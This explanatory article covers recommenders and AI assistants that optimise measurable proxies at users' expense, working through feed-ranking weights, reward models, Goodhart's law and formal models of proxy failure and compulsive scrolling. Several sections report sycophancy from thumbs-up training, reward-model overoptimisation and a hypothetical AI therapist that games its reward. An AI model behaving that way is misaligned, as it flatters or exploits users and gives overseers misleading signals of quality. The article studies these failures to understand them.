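# Recommenders and personal assistants that optimise one goal at the expense of the user's others

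## How recommenders and assistants use measurable stand-ins for what users want

A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or advice, for a particular person. An *assistant* is a language-model system that advises a user and may also act for them. Engineers build or train both to increase some quantity that a computer can record, called the system's *objective*. The objective seldom covers everything the user cares about.

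The makers of a hypothetical running app score it on the kilometres its users run each week, because phones record distance accurately and people who run more are generally fitter. By Thursday evening, one user has run 22 kilometres, but has slept badly and has a sore ankle. The app can suggest a rest day, half an hour of stretching or an eight-kilometre run. It suggests the run because rest and stretching add nothing to the weekly total. The app worked as designed, since it predicted the distances correctly and picked the largest, but its score left out rest and health.

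Weekly kilometres are a *proxy* here, a measurable quantity that designers use as the objective in place of what they want. If they mean to serve the runner, they want *user value*, which is how good a suggestion is for the user, counting everything the user cares about. The proxy looked reasonable because kilometres and user value rise together for most runners in most weeks.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

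*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence that many commercial recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter cuts possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand *candidates*. A slower model then scores each candidate for this user, and the system selects those with the highest scores. Many systems then compare the selected items with one another so that a single topic or source does not fill the screen.

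The scoring step holds the objective. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to react to the item in each of several ways, and the system combines the predictions in a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

Here p₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u will take the first action (such as a like) on item i, and w₁ is the weight the operator gives that action. Twitter published its weights in 2023, the first time a major social media platform had done so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The platform, now called X, published a newer set in 2026. Social Media Today lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −59 for muting and −234 for reporting.

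JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. It is therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude, as some people did, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large for a small predicted chance of one to move the score.

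This example uses four of X's weights with invented probabilities. The last column shows how the user would rate each post out of ten after thinking it over.

| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Report (−234) | Score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph from a walking club the user follows | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Stranger's insult aimed at the user's political party | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.54 | 2 |
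| Stranger's guide to new local bus routes | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.18 | 8 |

The insult scores 0.015 for likes, 0.60 for replies and 0.16 for copied links, less 0.234 for the one-in-a-thousand chance of a report. Its total of 0.54 puts it first, while the bus guide, which the user would value most, comes last. X's code also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, but that would leave the insult on top at 0.41. The choice of weights matters more. If the operator cuts the reply weight from 5 to 1 and keeps every prediction about the user the same, the photograph leads with 0.17, followed by the bus guide with 0.14 and the insult with 0.06.

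Setting such weights by hand is awkward when there are many of them. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from a team at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, reports hundreds of competing goals there, some belonging to users and others to video makers or the platform as a whole. The team replaced the hand-tuned sum with a neural network that learns a combined score for each user. But the network still learns from clicks, likes, viewing and similar records, and engineers still decide how heavily each counts during training.

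Newer recommenders generate an item's identifier directly, much as a language model generates a word. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that most such systems in deployment still pass a hundred or more candidates to a separate ranker or reward model, which scores them. Current research also still uses the weighted sum. *SurvEval* (2026), for example, estimates clicks, watch time, likes and shares separately and then adds them up with weights.

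Before operators adopt a change, they usually run an *A/B test*. They randomly split a sample of users into two groups, give one the old version and the other the new one, and compare what they do. Because the split is random, any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the change. In Kuaishou's tests, OneRec raised the time people spent in the company's main app by 0.54%, and in a lighter version by 1.24%.

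A/B tests provide good evidence about causes, but only for outcomes that someone has chosen to record. They also act as a second layer of optimisation. If a ranking formula has no term for time spent, but the company launches only revisions that increase it, then after fifty launches the feed will still have shifted towards increasing time spent. Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe a partial safeguard, in which teams set "guardrails" that limit how far a later change may lower another metric, such as the diversity of the items shown, though these also protect only what the company measures.

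### How an assistant comes to have an objective

A language model fresh from its first training predicts text. It has no measure of whether an answer is any good, and developers supply one from human judgement. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which OpenAI researchers had applied in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People read two or more answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a number r that accounts for those choices. A common form of the assumption is

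P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

so that two answers with equal rewards split the raters evenly, while a lead of one point corresponds to a preference about 73% of the time. In the last stage the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

An assistant's reward model plays roughly the same role as a feed's weighted sum. It is also a proxy, because it estimates which of two answers a rater would pick after reading both. A rater comparing two training plans for a sore ankle can judge which is clearer and more sensible, but can't tell how the ankle will be three weeks later.

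Developers can add ratings from ordinary users, which are plentiful and come from people with real problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) turned the heart emoji that chatbot users can attach to a reply into a training signal. Hearts were numerous and easy to read as approval, and they correlated with whether people kept using the product. Other candidate signals in the paper include thumbs up or down and whether the user returns the next day. According to the paper, developers often start by choosing a signal based on "vibes" and check it afterwards.

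*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a production chatbot tended to give a thumbs-up when it gave a concrete answer but not when it asked a clarifying question, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also gave thumbs-ups at the end of conversations, amid thanks and good wishes, which rewarded *sycophancy*, unwarranted agreement or praise that pleases the user. The chatbot's team therefore kept such signals as one of several scores for choosing between sample answers, but did not train on them directly.

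### What people do and what they say

Clicks, replies, hearts and return visits are forms of *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour. Stray, Halevy and colleagues define the term more fully as behaviour that occurs in the ordinary use of a platform and that people think correlates with value "to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders". Under this definition, a signal can count as engagement even if it is valuable only to the platform.

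Recommenders used ratings before they used engagement. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop with researchers and platform staff, traces recommenders to the mid-1990s, when GroupLens asked readers of Usenet forums to rate posts with a single keystroke. Netflix later relied on star ratings. Few people would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, which users produce without being asked. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using each reader's click history to select stories.

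In economists' terms, designers moved from stated to revealed preference. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers they want from what they do. There is some reason to rely on behaviour, since stating a preference commits people to nothing, and they sometimes name documentaries they only wish they wanted to watch. But behaviour on a feed is often quick and half-attentive. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The study's screening excluded only four people for showing no such gap. The sample was small and came from a paid online panel, so it cannot establish how common the gap is, though the paper cites a good deal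 of earlier work that found the same pattern.

A larger study suggests that ranking by engagement promotes posts that conflict with users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and examined their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be boosted into the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the ranking model counts those replies as interest.

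Logs record what a person chose but not what else would have suited them. Chen and colleagues studied recommenders given extra training to predict a shopper's next item, with every other candidate treated as a mistake. On a dataset of office products, this training improved the first ten results. But it cut the share of shoppers whose actual next item appeared among the top 500 candidates from 52.8% to 47.7%, because it had pushed down plausible alternatives that other, similar shoppers went on to choose.

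Operators can also take some account of what users say they want. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks how satisfied they are with its suggestions. Few users answer such surveys, so engineers train a model to predict the answers and add the prediction to the weighted sum as another term. Users can also state preferences through controls such as "see less often", but operators at the Partnership on AI workshop said that only 1 or 2% of their users do so.

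The preferences people show in their behaviour or state in surveys can both differ from user value. Behaviour can reflect habit or fatigue, and survey answers can reflect vanity or a poor guess about the future. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, place more trust in informed judgement after the fact. They propose showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking how well it matched their goals. That seems right for a running plan or a reading habit, but a ranking model needs a great many answers, and these arrive slowly and in small numbers.

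### Why a good proxy goes bad

A proxy can track user value closely when designers choose it, then stop doing so once a system optimises for it. This tendency is called *Goodhart's law*. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) paraphrases: a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

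The slogan covers several different processes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them.

An imperfect measure is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. Let M = G + error, where M is the proxy and G is the goal. Selecting items with a high M favours those with a high G, but also those with large errors that inflate their scores. If G and the error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, an item that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. The top of a news feed ranked by predicted clicks will therefore contain a disproportionate number of articles whose headlines promise more than the text delivers, even if no publisher planned it.

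With mild errors like these, picking the top item is still the best choice, even though the item falls short of expectations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Long-tailed errors make the strong form more likely. If a few items in a catalogue have enormous errors, those items make up more of the top picks as the system selects harder.

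*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Among people who watch videos for 20 to 40 minutes a day, longer viewing may well indicate better videos. A recommender that drives viewing to four hours a day is outside that range, and the extra minutes may come out of sleep.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. Viewers tend to finish videos they like and start another, so the number of videos played per session is some indication of their quality. If the operator switches on autoplay, the number rises but the videos are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a counterpart in assistants. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may come to use length as a sign of quality, and training against it then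 produces longer answers that are no better.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own aims. Publishers who know that a feed rewards clicks write headlines to attract them. After X published its 2026 weights, Social Media Today advised brands that the best way to maximise reach was to optimise for re-sharing. If enough accounts take that advice and urge their followers to copy links, a copied link becomes weaker evidence that a post was worth passing on.

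The different kinds need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the regressional kind the easiest to handle, since a designer can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores in proportion to their unreliability. Manheim and Garrabrant call the same effect unavoidable. Both are right, because discounting corrects the forecast but cannot add the information that the measure lacks. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in data from ordinary use. Replacing the proxy can also just replace one problem with another. Platforms fought clickbait by rewarding the time people spent on a page after clicking, and Stray, Vendrov and colleagues point out that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

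### Three conflicts

The running app gave bad advice because its proxy, a score based on distance, conflicted with what the user valued. The score ignored the condition of the user's ankle. The natural remedy is better measurement, so the app could ask about pain and sleep and give the answers some weight.

Suppose the app measures pain and sleep perfectly. The runner has entered a marathon five weeks away and badly wants to finish it, but also wants the ankle to heal. Better data won't resolve the conflict between these two goals, because somebody still has to decide how much the race matters compared with the ankle. Feeds raise the same problem over time, since an entertaining video may satisfy a viewer tonight when an informative one would have served them better over the year. It is also unclear which decision should count when a person plans one thing on Sunday and does another at midnight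 on Wednesday.

The remaining conflict is between the user and the provider. If the app's owner earns a commission on running shoes, the owner may profit from telling the runner that new shoes will fix the ankle. This is a *conflict of interest*, in which the system's provider gains from advice that is worse for the user. The objective may then measure exactly what the provider wants. Kuaishou's report lists "commercialization needs" among the considerations that its reward system has to meet besides user preferences.

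A provider that scores its system on engagement does not necessarily have a conflict of interest with its users. Partnership on AI notes that engagement is the dominant measure in practice even at the BBC, a public broadcaster, and that a system must engage people to be used at all. But a provider's interests can explain why it keeps using a poor proxy after the proxy's faults are well known. If a shoe company paid the running app's owner for every kilometre its users ran, adding ankle pain to the score would cost the owner money.

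## A model of a feed that optimises two of the four things its users value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model of omissions like the running app's to find out when optimising an incomplete proxy does more harm than good.

The model represents the world as a list of numbers called *attributes*, each measuring something a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, and a *utility function* combines them into a single measure of how good things are. A *resource constraint* prevents every attribute from being high at once. Each attribute has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take. The designer gives the system a proxy for utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

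The example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue (A); engagement quality, or how meaningful people's interactions are (B); diversity of content (C); and community well-being (D). Utility is the sum A + B + C + D. Users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen are represented by the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Because the values are squared, each further point uses more of the limit than the last. Raising ad revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle on A + B as a proxy for utility.

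### The feed in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start with a chronological or random feed, which is high in diversity and well-being. Suppose that A and B are both 1 and C and D are both 7, which uses the whole budget, and that the system raises A and B equally and takes equally from C and D.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
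| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises utility, because the feed starts low on revenue and good conversations and can gain 4 points of each while losing 2 points each of diversity and well-being. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls while the proxy keeps rising, so an operator who watched only the proxy would miss the decline. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by 1% and cutting utility from 16 to 14.1.

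The floor in this example is 0 because the model requires the cost of an attribute to increase with its value, and a square increases only from zero upwards.

The model counts ad revenue among the things a feed's users value, although they get little from it beyond a free service. It does so because the utility belongs to a "principal", who may be a user, a designer or a company. Without ad revenue, user value starts at 15, peaks at 15.8 when A and B are about 3.2, returns to 15 when they reach 5 and ends at 7.1. The four-way sum is highest when A and B are 5, so the best feed by that measure is no better for users than the one they had at the start. Even a complete proxy for the company's utility would leave that conflict of interest in place.

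### When an omission must do harm

In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If diversity were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise ad revenue and score higher, so it would not yet have reached the maximum. The proof depends on resources being limited. If well-being took up no attention or screen space, lowering it would free no resources for raising the proxy.

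The paper acknowledges that having the omitted attributes at their floors need not lower overall utility. If the constraint were A + B + C + D ≤ 16, each point added to one attribute would take one point from another. The system would still move everything into revenue and engagement quality, but utility would stay at 16 throughout. Harm requires diminishing returns, meaning that resources moved into an attribute add less utility as the attribute grows.

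The second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually take utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds exactly when utility and the constraint satisfy a condition called *compactness*. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction for ever without either violating the constraint or falling below any given level of utility. Diminishing returns in every attribute are enough to ensure compactness if utility and the constraint function are both sums over the attributes, and the amount that an extra point of an attribute adds to the constraint function never shrinks towards zero.

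The feed in this example cannot become arbitrarily bad. Utility is 14.1 when the proxy reaches its maximum, and lower floors would not change that, because negative values have positive squares and so use up budget instead of freeing it. The paper says its example meets the second theorem's conditions, but a sum of squares does not increase below zero as the theorem requires.

For harm to be unlimited, the model needs a different constraint, one that lets diversity and well-being fall below zero and frees one unit of budget for each point below zero. With floors of −10, A and B each finish at 7.7 and utility at −4.5. With floors of −50, A and B each finish at 10 and utility at −80. Each extra point of harm adds less revenue than the one before, but the proxy still rises, so the system continues. A real feed probably could not do this indefinitely, because people have only so many hours of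 attention to lose and can close the app.

An incomplete proxy can work if the floors are high enough. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 5, optimising A + B would bring every attribute to 5, the best state available. Some platforms create artificial floors of this kind by setting guardrails on other metrics.

The philosopher Neth argues from such cases in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it does not show that anyone will end up worse off unless the floors happen to be low. It is also too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, and proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

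Neth's alternative condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The example feed narrowly fails this test, because a feed with no diversity and 5.8 of everything else has a utility of 17.3, above the initial 16. Optimising the proxy still leaves users worse off, because the system removes well-being as well as diversity, and a feed with neither has a utility of at most 14.1. Neth's condition is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary. It is also much easier to apply than compactness, because it only requires judging whether any gain in revenue and engagement could make up for losing the omitted attributes altogether.

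The same arithmetic shows that even a partial improvement to measurement can help. If the designers added diversity to the proxy, the feed would end at 17.3, better than it began, even though well-being would still fall to zero.

These results describe where optimisation ends but not how fast it gets there. They also assume that the system can trade any attribute for any other. A real feed chooses posts, and a post that starts a good conversation may also improve community well-being. While the two rise together, a proxy that includes conversation also protects well-being. The harm begins when the system finds posts that increase conversation but reduce well-being, such as the political insult that drew replies because it annoyed people.

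### Holding things fixed or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to stop the system from affecting the omitted attributes. If diversity and well-being stay fixed, any increase in A + B raises utility by the same amount. In the worked feed, however, this remedy also prevents any improvement. Holding C and D at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of budget, and A and B are already as high as the other 2 units allow, so utility stays at 16 instead of rising to 20. The remedy works better when there is unused budget. If C and D had started at 5, the system could have raised A and B from 1 to 5 without changing C or D.

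The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. To decide what it should contain, the paper defines an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the extra budget that the increase uses. In the feed, a small increase in any attribute adds its own size to utility and uses budget at twice the attribute's current value, so

sensitivity = 1 / (2 × current value)

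At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality (A and B) and 0.07 for diversity and well-being (C and D). A unit of budget adds about seven times as much value in the first pair, so A + B is the right proxy at this stage. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, so moving budget between them no longer helps and the operator should stop. If A and B have already risen to 6 and C and D have fallen to 3.74, the sensitivities are 0.08 and 0.13, and the operator should switch the proxy to C + D to bring all four back toward 5.

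Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes raises utility if the system stays close enough to its starting point. They must assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees budget for the proxy. Otherwise it might sharply reduce diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

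The system must also change the world slowly compared with how often someone reviews it. An operator who checks the example feed when A and B are at 4 will find utility at 19.7 and rising. If the next check comes when A and B are at 7, utility will already have peaked and fallen to 16.

Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. At each step, the operator puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the system holds the rest fixed. In the worked feed, it could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which brings utility to 18, and then trade well-being for engagement quality until both of those are 5. The paper proves that this procedure reaches the best possible state if utility has no increasing returns and the cost of each attribute does not fall as that attribute grows.

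But this procedure requires the designers to know both the level of users' well-being and its effect on utility, and they left well-being out of the proxy because they could not measure it. Neth observes that if people could measure every attribute, they would have little reason to use a proxy.

He suggests a less demanding approach, in which people optimise a proxy for as long as things seem to be getting better, stop when they seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. This gives up any guarantee of reaching the best state, and someone must still notice a decline and identify its cause. Damage to a community may appear months after a change to the ranking, when the A/B test used to approve the change has ended. An election or a rival app may also have lowered well-being in the meantime. For feeds, the model gives operators a good reason to measure well-being even roughly,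 because they could use a measure that shows only the direction of change to decide when to stop.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can fail even when it includes everything users value, if it weighs the attributes wrongly. In one example, a restaurant agent's proxy includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. Cheap ingredients allow more meals, and a proxy that increases with both quantities may still have its maximum where satisfaction is zero.

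Their theorem concerns the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For each such state, some proxy increases with every attribute and leads to that state when a system optimises it. So if people consider one of those states terrible, optimising a proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to it.

In the example feed, moderate errors in the weights do little damage. A proxy that includes all four attributes but counts A and B twice as heavily as C and D gives a utility of 19.0, close to the maximum of 20. If it counts them seven times as heavily, utility ends at 16, where it began, and at ten times it falls to 15.5. The theorem proves that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say it does not show how likely designers are to choose one.

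Adding terms to a proxy can also introduce a new fault. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small reward for something valuable only as a means can lead a system to pursue it at the expense of the end. In the paper's opening example, an assistant sees a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. In the second case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream, but if it treats the vegetables as her goal, it will serve more of them.

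The formal version has three states: a common state, the means and the end. An agent usually waits in the common state, which has a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small chance at each step of reaching the means, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the end, which has a large reward and sends it back to the common state. If the chance is 2% and the large reward is 20, a full cycle takes 52 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step.

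Now suppose that the proxy gives the means a reward of 1 instead of a cost of 1, but is otherwise correct. A full cycle earns 21 proxy points, or 0.40 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay at the means forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible, even though the proxy reward for the end is twenty times the proxy reward for the means.

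Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, has the same result if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. Their proof covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever people can rarely reach the most rewarding states and a system can keep returning to a means that is worth little in itself.

Ordinary training on human comparisons can cause the confusion. People often choose an option because of what they expect it to lead to, but a standard reward model treats the choice as a sign of how good the option is in itself. Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw this in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the trained agent stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high.

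Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional therapy. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. A reward model may learn to reward the one-minute successes for their own sake. Because a cured patient leaves, the system can then get more reward by prompting short successes indefinitely. A provider could correct this fault once it noticed, but the system might then pursue another intermediate step instead.

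In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same team (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the limits of fixed objectives in general, focusing on those that score outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about. They argue that if the system is capable enough, a designer would need to supply an impractical amount of information to make such an objective safe. The objective must identify a great many acceptable outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that this could mean millions or billions of outcomes, each needing terabytes to describe.

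The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This assumption fits feeds poorly, because a user's dislike of one insult is good evidence that they will dislike the next. An extension allows for groups of similar outcomes, and the paper argues that the number of groups would still be enormous for a very capable agent. The result seems much more relevant to such agents than to software that ranks posts.

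Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, "Goldilocks' Law". Even a little information about what people want can be enough to do better than acting with none, if designers limit how hard the system optimises by keeping it close to its original behaviour or stopping its training early. Similarly, stopping the worked feed at any point where A and B are between 1 and 7 leaves utility above its initial level. Marklund and colleagues expect that updating the objective as the system runs would also help, but they leave open under what conditions it would prevent a catastrophe.

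## A model of users who keep scrolling when they want to stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that is trying to make its users happy but fails because it infers what they want from what they do. The paper introduces the model with the example of a host who refills a bowl of potato crisps after a guest empties it. The host wants to please the guest, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have been glad of more.

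The feed in the previous section went wrong because its designers left diversity and well-being out of the proxy. The platform in this model is designed only to maximise user value, but it goes wrong because it relies on revealed preference, and people sometimes choose things they would rather not have chosen.

The model divides each user into two selves. The *impulsive self* reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the *reflective self* takes over and decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the chance that the impulsive self will keep the user there too long.

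### The two phases of a session

Four quantities determine what happens:

- *Item value* (v) is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- The *outside option* (W) is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *Span* (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *Moreishness* (p) is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user carries on automatically.

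In the first phase of a session, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. If the last wanted item fails to appeal, the user leaves at once and the second phase has no items. On average it has p/(1 − p). These items are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each still costs W. Adding the phases together gives

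expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self does not open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
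| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the operator keeps increasing this feed's moreishness, sessions double in length and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts. They prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest sessions leave the user with zero utility, because the operator can keep lengthening them until the user has no reason to open the app.

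### When moreish items are also better

A lively presenter may make a science video both harder to leave and more worth watching. Suppose item value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, and the other numbers stay the same. Utility is then 5 + 4p − p/(1 − p).

Utility rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where the average session has six items. By p = 0.75 utility has fallen back to 5, although sessions have grown to eight items. Engagement peaks near p = 0.90, where sessions average 13.6 items and utility is zero. Up to p = 0.5, an operator who lengthens sessions also helps the user, but the operator can't tell from session lengths where this stops.

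Sessions can also grow too long without any impulsive behaviour. Suppose a platform replaces one short repair video with a long series, so that v falls to 1.4 and q rises to 0.9, with p at zero. The average session grows from five items to ten, while utility falls from 5 to 4. The user stays willingly because each remaining part is still worth watching, but would have preferred the short version. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best feed, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and lower value per item. They also prove that engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, though it can be in other cases too.

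### What session data can't distinguish

From the five-item session with no moreishness, an operator could raise the average length to six items in two ways. Content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, with a span of 0.83, would raise utility from 5 to 6, while content with a moreishness of 0.5 would lower utility to 4. An A/B test would show the same increase in length in either case, and the operator would be right to attribute it to the new content.

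The full distribution of session lengths does not help either, because exchanging the values of p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. Suppose each item is worth 4. On a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the average session has five wanted items and one unwanted, and its utility is 14. On a feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, it has two wanted items and four unwanted, and its utility is 2.

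Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra data. For example, a platform could ask people how satisfied they were after a session and compare their answers with the session's length. If moreishness exceeds span, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, and if span exceeds moreishness, it eventually rises. The platform would need only enough answers to see the direction, which matters because few users answer surveys.

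A survey could also ask how long people had meant to stay. The difference between intended and actual use is an estimate of p/(1 − p), and so of moreishness. Minimising this difference would be a poor objective, because the best feed in the science-video example includes one unwanted item per session, while a person who never opens the app sees none.

Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are also a warning sign, because people with better things to do stop visiting sooner. In the first worked feed, a user whose outside option is worth 1.2 instead of 1 stops visiting once p passes 0.77. If the operator raises p from 0.75 to 0.8, the feed loses this user, while the remaining users' sessions lengthen from eight items to nine.

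Changes to the interface can help test whether a feed is holding users against their wishes. The model treats a suggested break as an item with low value and low moreishness that leaves the reflective self's interest intact. Suppose breaks with no value or moreishness replace one item in ten. In the example feed with p = 0.8, sessions shorten from 9 items to 8.1 and utility rises from 1 to 1.9. In the feed with no moreishness, utility falls from 5 to 4.4 because the breaks only waste time. If many users leave at a break, the feed was probably holding them against their wishes. Autoplay is the opposite test, since it should increase viewing most for the most moreish content.

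Showing more suggestions on the screen makes it more likely that one of them will tempt the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. More options also help the reflective self find something good, but an operator who chooses the number to maximise engagement will usually offer too many.

### What it costs a user to steer the feed

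Users might try to correct a feed themselves by ignoring whatever tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates when this is worthwhile. In the model, the algorithm maximises engagement. The user's reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long the user then stays.

In one of the paper's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose calm music is worth 5 to this listener at each step and the singer's songs are worth 4. The algorithm plays the singer by default because the singer keeps people listening longer and enough other users want those songs. If the listener refuses the singer once, they give up 4 now to gain an extra 1 at every later step.

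Refusing pays only if the listener looks far enough ahead. If r(b) is the reward from the better item and r(a) the reward from the tempting one, the user's planning horizon must exceed

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

which is five steps here. If the singer were worth only 2, the threshold would be 1.7 steps. The burden is therefore heaviest when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm has no reason to change. The loss is small at each step but keeps growing, while a far-sighted listener pays a fixed cost once.

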